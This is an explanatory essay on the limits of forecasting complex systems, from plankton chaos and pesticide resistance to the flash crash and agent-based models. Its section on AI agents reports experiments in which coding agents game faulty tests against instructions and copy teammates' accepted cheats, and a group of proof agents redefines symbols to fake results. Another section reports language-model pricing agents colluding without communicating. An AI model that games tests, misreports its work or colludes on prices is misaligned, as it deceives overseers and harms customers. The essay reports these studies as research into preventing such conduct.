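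In the best-known measurement of how far ahead an ecosystem can be predicted, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues kept bacteria, algae and tiny animals in a tank of Baltic seawater under constant conditions. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008) analyses 2,319 days of their twice-weekly counts. The populations kept fluctuating, some by several orders of magnitude. A neural network's forecasts explained 70–90% of the variation in most species a few days ahead, but were no longer useful after 15 to 30 days. Small differences between similar states of the community doubled about every 12 days.

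That horizon equals 5 to 15 plankton generations, and Benincà and colleagues suggest that many other food webs may be predictable for a similar number of generations. For animals that breed once a year, that would be 5 to 15 years, though this extrapolates from a single tank. A better model might have forecast the plankton somewhat further ahead.

In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022), Tanya Rogers and colleagues found evidence of chaos in more than 30% of 172 population records from outside the laboratory, most often in plankton and insects and least often in birds and mammals. Older one-dimensional models, which account only for the species' own numbers, had detected it in fewer than 10%.

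However, chaos did not cause the failures in Queensland or China. People can predict that more insects will survive without sparrows even if they cannot predict how many locusts a county will have next June.

### The arithmetic of resistance

Suppose one insect in a million can survive an insecticide and passes this ability to all its offspring. Each generation, the insecticide kills 90% of the susceptible insects and none of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to susceptible insects then rises tenfold per generation, so the two types are equally common after six generations.

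| Generations treated so far | Resistant share | Share killed by the next treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 9% | 82% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% |
| 7 | 91% | 8% |

Someone who monitored only the death rate would notice almost nothing for four generations, and three generations later the insecticide would be nearly useless. A test that detects one resistant insect in a thousand would give warning three generations before resistant insects became as common as susceptible ones.

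In general,

generations until parity = ln(S/R) / ln(1/s)

S/R is the starting number of susceptible insects for each resistant one, and s is the share of susceptible insects that survive each treatment. As with weather forecasts, the starting point matters little because of the logarithm. If only one insect in a billion were resistant, parity would come after nine generations instead of six. The strength of the treatment matters more. With the original ratio, parity comes after three generations if each treatment kills 99% of susceptible insects, and after about twenty if it kills 50%.

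Six generations take 12 weeks for houseflies that breed every two weeks, and six years for a pest that breeds once a year. Resistance usually takes longer to spread in real populations, because some insects escape treatment and susceptible ones arrive from elsewhere. Even so, houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, within a few years of its first widespread use.

Bacteria can divide several times a day, but resistance in a hospital also depends on how they spread between patients. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14% of *Staphylococcus* infections resisted penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. The ratio of resistant to susceptible infections therefore rose about ninefold in two years.

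### Why the date is harder to predict

If resistant individuals exist and treatment continues, their share will rise unless resistance reduces their survival or reproduction enough to outweigh its benefit. Resistance is therefore one of the safer forecasts in biology. Alexander Fleming warned about it in 1945, when penicillin had just come into general use.

The date when resistance will appear is less certain, partly because there may be no resistant individual yet. If a population produces one every ten years on average, there is a 10% chance of one appearing in the first year and a 14% chance of none appearing in twenty years. Doctors still treat *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes strep throat, with penicillin after eighty years.

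Experts have also wrongly concluded that an intervention was likely to keep working because it had worked for many years. Farmers began using the weedkiller glyphosate in 1974. In 1997 scientists at its maker, Monsanto, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to it, although Australian researchers had reported resistant ryegrass the year before. In the American weed Palmer amaranth, resistance later came from a mechanism that few had expected. Some plants carried more than a hundred copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so they made more of the enzyme than the weedkiller could disable.

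In the 1950s, Japanese researchers found dysentery bacteria that resisted several drugs at once. This was possible because bacteria can pass whole sets of resistance genes to one another. A forecast that assumed a separate mutation for each drug would have made this combination seem almost impossible.

### When the weapon evolves too

The myxoma virus's effect on rabbits depended on how both evolved. When Australia released the virus on the mainland in 1950, it killed more than 99% of infected rabbits. Within a few years, most viruses in the wild were milder strains, many of which killed 70–95%. These strains spread more easily because rabbits that died quickly gave mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus, and those that recovered quickly also infected fewer others.

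The rabbits also evolved resistance. Frank Fenner and colleagues gave a standard strain of the virus to young rabbits from a wild population that had been through repeated epidemics. The strain originally killed about 90% of young rabbits from that population, but only about a quarter after seven epidemics. In 2019 Joel Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of rabbits from before and after the epidemics in Australia, Britain and France, and found that many of the same gene variants had become more common in all three countries. Biologists might therefore partly predict how a population will adapt if the useful variants are already present.

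Some Australian strains of the virus from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits by suppressing their immune systems, with symptoms unlike those of the original disease, so the virus had not simply become milder. On Macquarie Island, many live rabbits had antibodies to the virus in 2004. Springer takes this as a sign of resistance, but Dowding and colleagues say it shows exposure and does not establish that the rabbits were resistant or that the virus had weakened.

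### Plans that allow for resistance

Combining drugs makes resistance less likely because an organism then needs two rare changes to survive. If one tuberculosis bacterium in a million resists drug A and one in a million independently resists drug B, only one in a trillion resists both. A patient with 100 million bacteria would have about 100 that resist each drug, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having one that resists both.

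In a British trial published in 1950, resistance to streptomycin developed in 33 of 49 tuberculosis patients who received that drug alone, but in only 5 of 48 who also received a second drug. Combining drugs is less effective at preventing resistance if patients stop taking one of them, or if a single change makes the bacteria resistant to both.

Bt crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce proteins that kill certain insects. To slow the evolution of resistance, farmers plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge where susceptible insects survive. If an insect needs two resistant copies of a gene, one from each parent, to survive on the Bt crop, the rare survivors will mostly mate with insects from the refuge. Their offspring will inherit only one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

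Suppose one gene copy in a thousand is resistant, 10% of insects grow up in the refuge, and all the survivors mate at random. Resistant copies then take more than 100 generations to reach half the total if an insect needs two of them to survive, but only four if one is enough. A reviewer can therefore ask for a laboratory test of insects with one resistant copy and for evidence that farmers will plant the refuges.

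Field results broadly fit this theory. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade. In India, where few farmers planted them, researchers found resistance about six years after Bt cotton arrived. The two places also differ in climate and farming practice, so refuges may not explain the whole difference. Bt maize kills western corn rootworm less completely, and resistant rootworms were damaging fields in Iowa within six years.

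In 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops. Of 73 combinations of pest, country and Bt protein, 26 showed resistance that reduced the crop's effectiveness in the field, 17 showed early warning signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility.

Adaptive dosing applies a similar idea to cancer treatment. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones with less competition. Doctors can instead pause treatment while many sensitive cells remain, so that these hold back the resistant ones.

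Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues tested this in men with advanced prostate cancer. They gave the drug abiraterone until a blood marker of the cancer had halved, stopped until the marker returned to its starting level, then restarted the drug. In their 2022 results, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 men treated this way, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment. The groups were not randomised, so they may have differed in other ways. Researchers have since set up a larger randomised trial, ANZadapt, to compare the two approaches. Pausing treatment also risks giving the cancer time to grow if the sensitive cells do not hold back the resistant ones.

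## Automated decision systems that react to one another

Software can respond to a change faster than any driver or insect can. When several programs set prices or trade shares in the same market, or write code in the same codebase, each responds to what the others have just done. The result depends on how their rules combine, and often nobody has examined the rules together.

In spring 2011 Amazon listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a biologist who followed the listing worked out why. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

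Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268:

price after n rounds = starting price × 1.268ⁿ

At that rate a price doubles about every three days and grows from $135 to $23.7 million in 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97.

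Both pricing rules probably had sensible purposes. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if someone ordered one. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83 and kept it there. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have drifted slowly down. A reviewer needed both multipliers to tell whether prices would rise or fall, and with both could have predicted the prices weeks ahead.

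### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can form similar loops in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

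| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. In all they trade nearly 140,000. The price falls by 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
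| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling. |

The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume usually suggests plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, traders were reselling the contracts the program had sold them, and the resales also counted as volume.

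An invented example shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose that other trading amounts to V₀ contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading, counting both the sale and the resales:

volume next minute = V₀ + 0.09 × k × volume this minute

If buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and volume settles 10% above V₀. If k is 5, volume settles 82% above V₀, and if k is 10, it settles at ten times V₀. If k is above about 11, volume and selling keep growing until the program has no contracts left to sell. The fund company chose the 9%, but k depended on other firms' programs.

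The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade on, and a few well-known shares traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

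### Disagreement about the cause

Three later papers, all titled *The Flash Crash*, examine different parts of the regulators' explanation. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied E-mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts responded to price changes the same way during the crash as before it. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Someone who had studied them earlier that week could have described their behaviour correctly without foreseeing the crash. These findings support the regulators' explanation but are not independent evidence for it, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the same research.

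Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a breakdown in the links between markets. The trading between futures and shares that spread the selling in 1987 also brings in buyers from other markets. If it stops, a seller has to rely on buyers in their own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that these links failed just before the crash and estimates that the crash cost the fund company $99–230 million, but adds that the true cause is still not understood.

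In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but his plea didn't establish what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analysed the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and found that sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

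Researchers are less sure what caused the recovery. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so either event, or both, may have helped. Researchers can't rerun the afternoon without the pause, and they don't have the trading programs' code.

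### Why learning adds unpredictability

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Programs that learn also change their behaviour in response to one another, which can produce chaos even in a children's game.

In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer modelled two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player keeps a running score of how well each move has done and plays the better-scoring moves more often. When one player's gain is always the other's loss and ties slightly favour one of them, many starting points lead to chaotic play, and the players never settle into playing each move a third of the time.

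A simpler game shows why memory and opposed interests matter. Two programs each choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Each program updates a score for both sides, using the average payoff that side would earn against the opponent's current mix:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff

α is the share of its past scores that the program discards each round. It plays heads with odds of e^(βd) to 1, where d is the lead of heads over tails in its scores and β is how strongly it responds to that lead. Near a 50–50 mix, each round multiplies any deviation by √((1 − α)² + β²). If instead both programs win when the coins match, each round multiplies a deviation by both towards the same side by 1 − α + β. The table uses β = 0.4.

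| Share forgotten each round | One wins what the other loses | Both win if the coins match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64: they settle at 50–50 | 0.90: they settle at 50–50 |
| 5% | 1.03: they keep circling | 1.35: they settle on heads or on tails |

Old deviations fade before they can build up if the systems have a short memory. With a long memory, opposing systems keep reacting to each other's changes, while cooperating systems stay on whichever side they happened to favour early on.

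Tobias Galla and Farmer found a similar pattern in 2013 in randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and a comparable learning rule. Players with short memories converged on one outcome. With long memories, players with aligned interests could settle on any of a huge number of outcomes, while players with opposed interests often cycled or behaved chaotically, sometimes so irregularly that their play was effectively random. In 2018 they and James Sanders showed that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

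These were simple learners in artificial games, so the results don't show how often real trading programs are chaotic. They do mean that a reviewer could know every program's learning rule exactly and still be unable to predict the programs' moves far ahead.

### High prices without an agreement

Learning programs can also settle on an outcome that harms everyone else. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated firms whose programs learned to set prices by trial and error. In the main version, two firms each had costs of 1 per unit, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92. The programs received the previous round's prices but could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

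After hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, the pricing programs usually earned 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. They had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Punishing a price cut with a period of low prices can make a high price stable. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at high prices. A shop that undercuts the other earns $130 that day, but then earns only $80 a day during five days of low prices. It gains $30 and then loses $100, which leaves it $70 worse off than if it had kept its price high.

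The programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from about 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that some seemingly collusive results arise because the programs stop experimenting too early, not because they have learned a clever strategy. Customers would pay the high price either way, but the remedy might depend on which explanation is correct.

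Language models don't need the long training that made it doubtful firms would get such results in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave the pricing task to agents based on language models, which soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower but still above the competitive level when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A reviewer would have found nothing about collusion in either prompt. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets between them without communicating directly.

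Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose their pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues inferred from price patterns which German petrol stations had adopted such software. Margins did not rise at stations without nearby competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, so a trial at one station would have missed the effect.

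Competition law has mostly dealt with firms that share data or software. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not restrained trade simply by separately licensing the same pricing software. That November RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed in a settlement with the US Justice Department to stop using landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. Since January 2026 California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into following the algorithm's prices. None of this clearly covers Calvano's programs, which had no agreement and were connected only by competing in the same market.

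### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested whether cheating spreads through such teams. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

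Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. The record automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

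Testing agents one at a time would poorly predict how a team behaves. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the system then accepts that cheat and shows it to the other agents, most of them may copy it.

The label affected how often agents copied cheats, but they also copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy because acceptance works as permission and because the record shows them a method that passes when every honest solution fails.

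Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't show that the neighbours caused the difference, but the experiments that varied the record at random support that explanation. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when agents solved both problems in one conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

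Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

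Researchers at Google DeepMind saw cheating arise in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, although no one had planted an example of it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

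The size of a group can also affect how predictable it is. In a 2026 paper, Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues had language models play a simple coordination game in groups of different sizes. Interaction could strengthen a model's own bias, override it or create a new one, and the effect did not grow in proportion to group size. Above a certain size, the group's behaviour closely followed a mathematical prediction. A large population can therefore be easier to forecast than a small one, but a test with five agents may be a poor guide to how five thousand will behave.

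### Tests, limits and pauses

A reviewer approving one of these systems can ask for it to be tested in a population like the one it will join, with the same shared records, competitors and incentives. Vaid's experiments and the German petrol stations show that such tests can reveal effects that testing one system alone misses. It is difficult to know which other systems will be present. Bordeebook could not have tested its rule against profnath's without knowing that profnath's existed, but it could have tested it against a range of simple rules, including one that always sets a slightly lower price.

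Rate limits give people time to notice a problem. If Amazon had let sellers raise a price by at most 10% a day, the book would have taken about 127 days to go from $135 to $23.7 million instead of 51. Only a price ceiling would have stopped the rise. The evidence from 2010 is a single comparison between the fund company's 20-minute sale and its earlier sale over several hours, when the market was also calmer.

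Circuit breakers have a mixed record. The five-second pause in 2010 came just before the recovery, but so did the correction of the late trade reports. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the breaker could stop them.

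A breaker also can't distinguish a loop between programs from real news. Interactive Brokers reports that the Chicago exchange's automatic trading pauses in share-index futures were triggered several times on 9 April 2025, after the US announced a pause in tariffs. Neither a breaker nor a rate limit would detect programs that had settled on a steady high price. To detect that, a reviewer needs an estimate of the competitive price for comparison.

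For AI agents, the timing of a warning seems to matter most. When an honest agent warned its teammates about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of them cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated after the same warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record might work even better, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.

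## Simulating how people will react: agent-based models

Planners often can't test a plan on the people it will affect, so some test it on simulated people. An agent-based model is a computer program made up of agents, each representing a person, household or firm, and rules for what each agent does. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) gives the example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% when its unsold stock exceeds a target. Total output and the general level of prices result from all the agents following their rules, not from an equation for the whole economy.

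To check a plan, the modeller writes the rules and adjusts them until the simulated past resembles the real one. The modeller then runs the program many times with the plan and many times without it, using different random numbers each time. The reviewer compares the range of outcomes with the plan to the range without it.

### Masks in a town of 10,000

In an invented example, ten people in a town of 10,000 catch a new virus, and a planner proposes that everyone wear masks. Each infected agent can infect others for one week and is then immune. A modeller tries two versions of the agents' behaviour. In the "fixed" version, they always keep their normal contacts. In the "cautious" version, they halve their contacts whenever the previous week had more than 100 new cases.

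| Average number of people each infected agent would infect if nobody were immune | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal contacts | 2 | 1.5 |
| Halved contacts | 1 | 0.75 |

The next table shows new cases in every second week, with chance averaged out.

| Week | Fixed, no masks | Fixed, masks | Cautious, no masks | Cautious, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 22 | 40 | 22 |
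| 4 | 154 | 50 | 154 | 50 |
| 6 | 536 | 107 | 140 | 107 |
| 8 | 1,314 | 218 | 121 | 111 |
| 10 | 1,354 | 396 | 99 | 110 |
| 12 | 469 | 584 | 152 | 106 |
| Total infected by week 12 | 7,601 | 2,458 | 1,378 | 870 |

If behaviour is fixed, masks prevent about 5,100 infections in 12 weeks. If people are cautious, masks prevent only about 500, because people would have protected themselves anyway. But with masks, cautious people halve their contacts in only three of the 12 weeks instead of seven, a benefit that a reviewer who counted only infections would miss.

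Chance matters most when an outbreak is small. Suppose an outbreak starts with one infected traveller, and the number of people each agent infects varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution). It dies out by itself in about 20% of runs without masks and 42% of runs with them. A modeller who ran each case only once would have a 12% chance of seeing the outbreak die out without masks and take off with them.

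### What the agents can adapt to

The cautious agents respond to the plan by taking fewer precautions when masks keep cases down. Agent-based models can therefore address part of the Lucas critique, the problem that a policy changes the behaviour its forecast relies on.

The modeller still has to decide how the agents adapt. According to Axtell and Farmer, such rules can come from the modeller's own knowledge, experts, experiments or records of behaviour. These sources usually describe how people behaved before the plan. If masks made people feel safe enough to ignore anything below 300 cases a week, a model whose agents become alarmed at 100 would be wrong, even though its agents adapt.

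### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built a model of Austria with one agent for every person and business. The agents work, buy, borrow and produce in 62 industries. For each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, the researchers set the model to match the economy in that quarter, ran it 500 times, and used the average as the forecast.

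They compared it with four standard models. An autoregression (AR) forecasts each variable from its own last value. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the last values of several variables, and a vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships between them. A DSGE model, which central banks often use, describes households and firms that plan ahead. The table gives each model's typical error in forecasting GDP, calculated from the published results.

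| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.52% | 1.26% | 2.89% |
| VAR | 0.45% | 1.78% | 5.83% |
| VECM | 0.40% | 0.77% | 2.06% |
| DSGE | 0.51% | 1.36% | 2.78% |
| Agent-based | 0.51% | 1.33% | 2.97% |

The agent-based model simulates millions of agents, but its GDP forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the AR, an equation with one variable, or the VAR at any of these lead times. Poledna and colleagues regard it as the first agent-based model able to compete with standard ones, which is an advance. The test used revised statistics that forecasters did not have at the time, and it covered a decade without a financial crash or a pandemic.

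*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) applies a later version of the approach to 38 countries. In the paper's example of Austria from 2015 to 2018, the model forecast household consumption well, but it and every other model in the comparison failed to forecast investment.

One difficulty is choosing the starting state. Standard models start from totals such as GDP, which governments publish. An agent-based model needs a starting state for every household and firm, and the modeller usually has to invent many of them. If the invented states are inconsistent with each other, the simulated economy moves sharply as households and firms adjust, which spoils the forecast. Axtell and Farmer call this an open problem.

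The Austrian agents would also respond too slowly to some new policies. They predict growth and inflation from past values, so if the central bank announced a higher inflation target, they would not expect higher inflation until inflation had begun to rise.

### An epidemic model that informed a lockdown

In September 2020 the Australian state of Victoria had to decide when to ease its COVID-19 restrictions. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how the government used Covasim, an agent-based model in which people belong to households, schools and workplaces. The modellers simulated the epidemic from its beginning and kept 1,000 runs that resembled the recorded cases. They then continued each run with restrictions eased on either 14 or 28 September.

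In the model, waiting the extra two weeks more than halved the risk that cases would surge again. The government kept the restrictions, partly because of this result, and began to ease them on 28 September. Cases kept falling, and Victoria eliminated community transmission that spring. This is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because Victoria might have done so even if it had eased restrictions earlier.

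Covasim did worse at forecasting case numbers. In mid-2020, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues projected cases for 72 places two to three months ahead (*Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, 2023). They tried several assumptions about future restrictions and used the lowest and highest results as the range. The actual number fell within that range in only 27 places. For Paris, the highest projection was that 0.52% of the population would test positive in 30 days, but 3.7% did.

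Many of the projections failed partly because governments kept changing their restrictions. In 51 projections, the modellers correctly assumed when restrictions would change, and 25 of those projections were right. Of the other 21, only 2 were right.

Scott and colleagues argue that a model can be very uncertain about the course of an epidemic and still show which policy is better. As with New York's toll, errors that affect the forecasts for both policies equally cancel out when the policies are compared, but an error about how people will react to one of them does not.

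### Taxpayers and a tax-setter that learn

Some modellers let agents learn their behaviour instead of writing it into the rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) applied this approach to income tax. Simulated workers learned by trial and error how to earn and how hard to work, while a simulated government learned which tax rates gave the best results for society.

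Learning on both sides is unstable because each side's best choice changes as the other learns. The team therefore trained the workers on random taxes before letting the government learn, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In a simple economy where economists can calculate the best tax rates, the system found nearly the same rates. In more complex economies, where the best rates can't be calculated this way, it balanced equality and productivity better than the tax systems it was compared with.

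An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the learned taxes also performed well when simulated workers behaved strategically to reduce what they owed. But these workers could learn only the responses that the program allowed. If the program gives them no way to emigrate or hire an accountant, training cannot reveal that real people would do so. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies in practice.

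### Simulating people with language models

*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that hand-written rules limit agent-based models to areas where people's behaviour is already well understood. It proposes asking a language model what each simulated person would do.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of how well language models imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.

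The first version of the paper reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered again two weeks later, not the share of answers that matched. The team made this adjustment because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the latest version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4% of the participants' answers and the participants matched 79.5% of their own, which gives 87% by the same calculation.

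The figure is less impressive given that choosing the most common answer to every question matches 59.3% of people's answers, or 75% on the adjusted scale. Given only a person's demographic details, the model did hardly better, matching 60.4%. Given both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it matched 72.8%.

Surveys measure opinions, but a reviewer usually needs to know what people will do. In games played for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The best simulations ranked the experiments' effects well, but typically made them 4.9 times too large. In one experiment that had no detectable effect on people, simulations based on demographic details showed a significant effect.

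Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change and action on it. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models did. But their estimates of how much each method changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the statistical models.

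Checking that simulated people give realistic answers therefore doesn't show that they react realistically. Li and Ji found that the prompt that best reproduced people's answers usually made the estimates of effects less accurate. One reason may be that the language models linked beliefs too closely to actions. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in one model's simulations.

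Li and Ji used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may do better. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem, though they tested only five experiments. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) also cites a simulation of vaccine hesitancy in which agents based on census data sometimes acted in ways that didn't fit their assigned demographics.

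### Errors that more runs don't remove

In the town example, the versions with fixed and cautious agents produce exactly the same cases for the first four weeks, so a modeller with only those data can't tell which version is right. Yet without masks, their total infections differ more than fivefold by week 12. Larger models have more rules that the data may not be enough to determine. Testing ten values for each setting means 1,000 combinations with three settings and ten billion with ten.

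The Austrian forecasts have the same problem. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a model with very different agents, in which firms open, compete and close. It forecast Austria's economy about as well as Poledna and colleagues' model. The paper concludes that most of the accuracy comes from the data both models use on what industries buy from one another. If so, good GDP forecasts are weak evidence that the rules for people's behaviour are correct, and a reviewer of a new policy needs those rules to be correct.

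Results can also depend on small details. Lowering the cautious agents' alarm level from 100 cases to 98 reduces cases without masks in week 11 from 175 to 88, because the agents stay cautious for one more week. The 12-week total changes much less, from 1,378 to 1,293. In a model of bank borrowing that Axtell and Farmer describe, a cycle of booms and crashes appears suddenly at full size as a setting changes. In simulations based on language models, rewording the prompt can also change the results, as James Bisbee and colleagues found in a 2024 study cited in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026).

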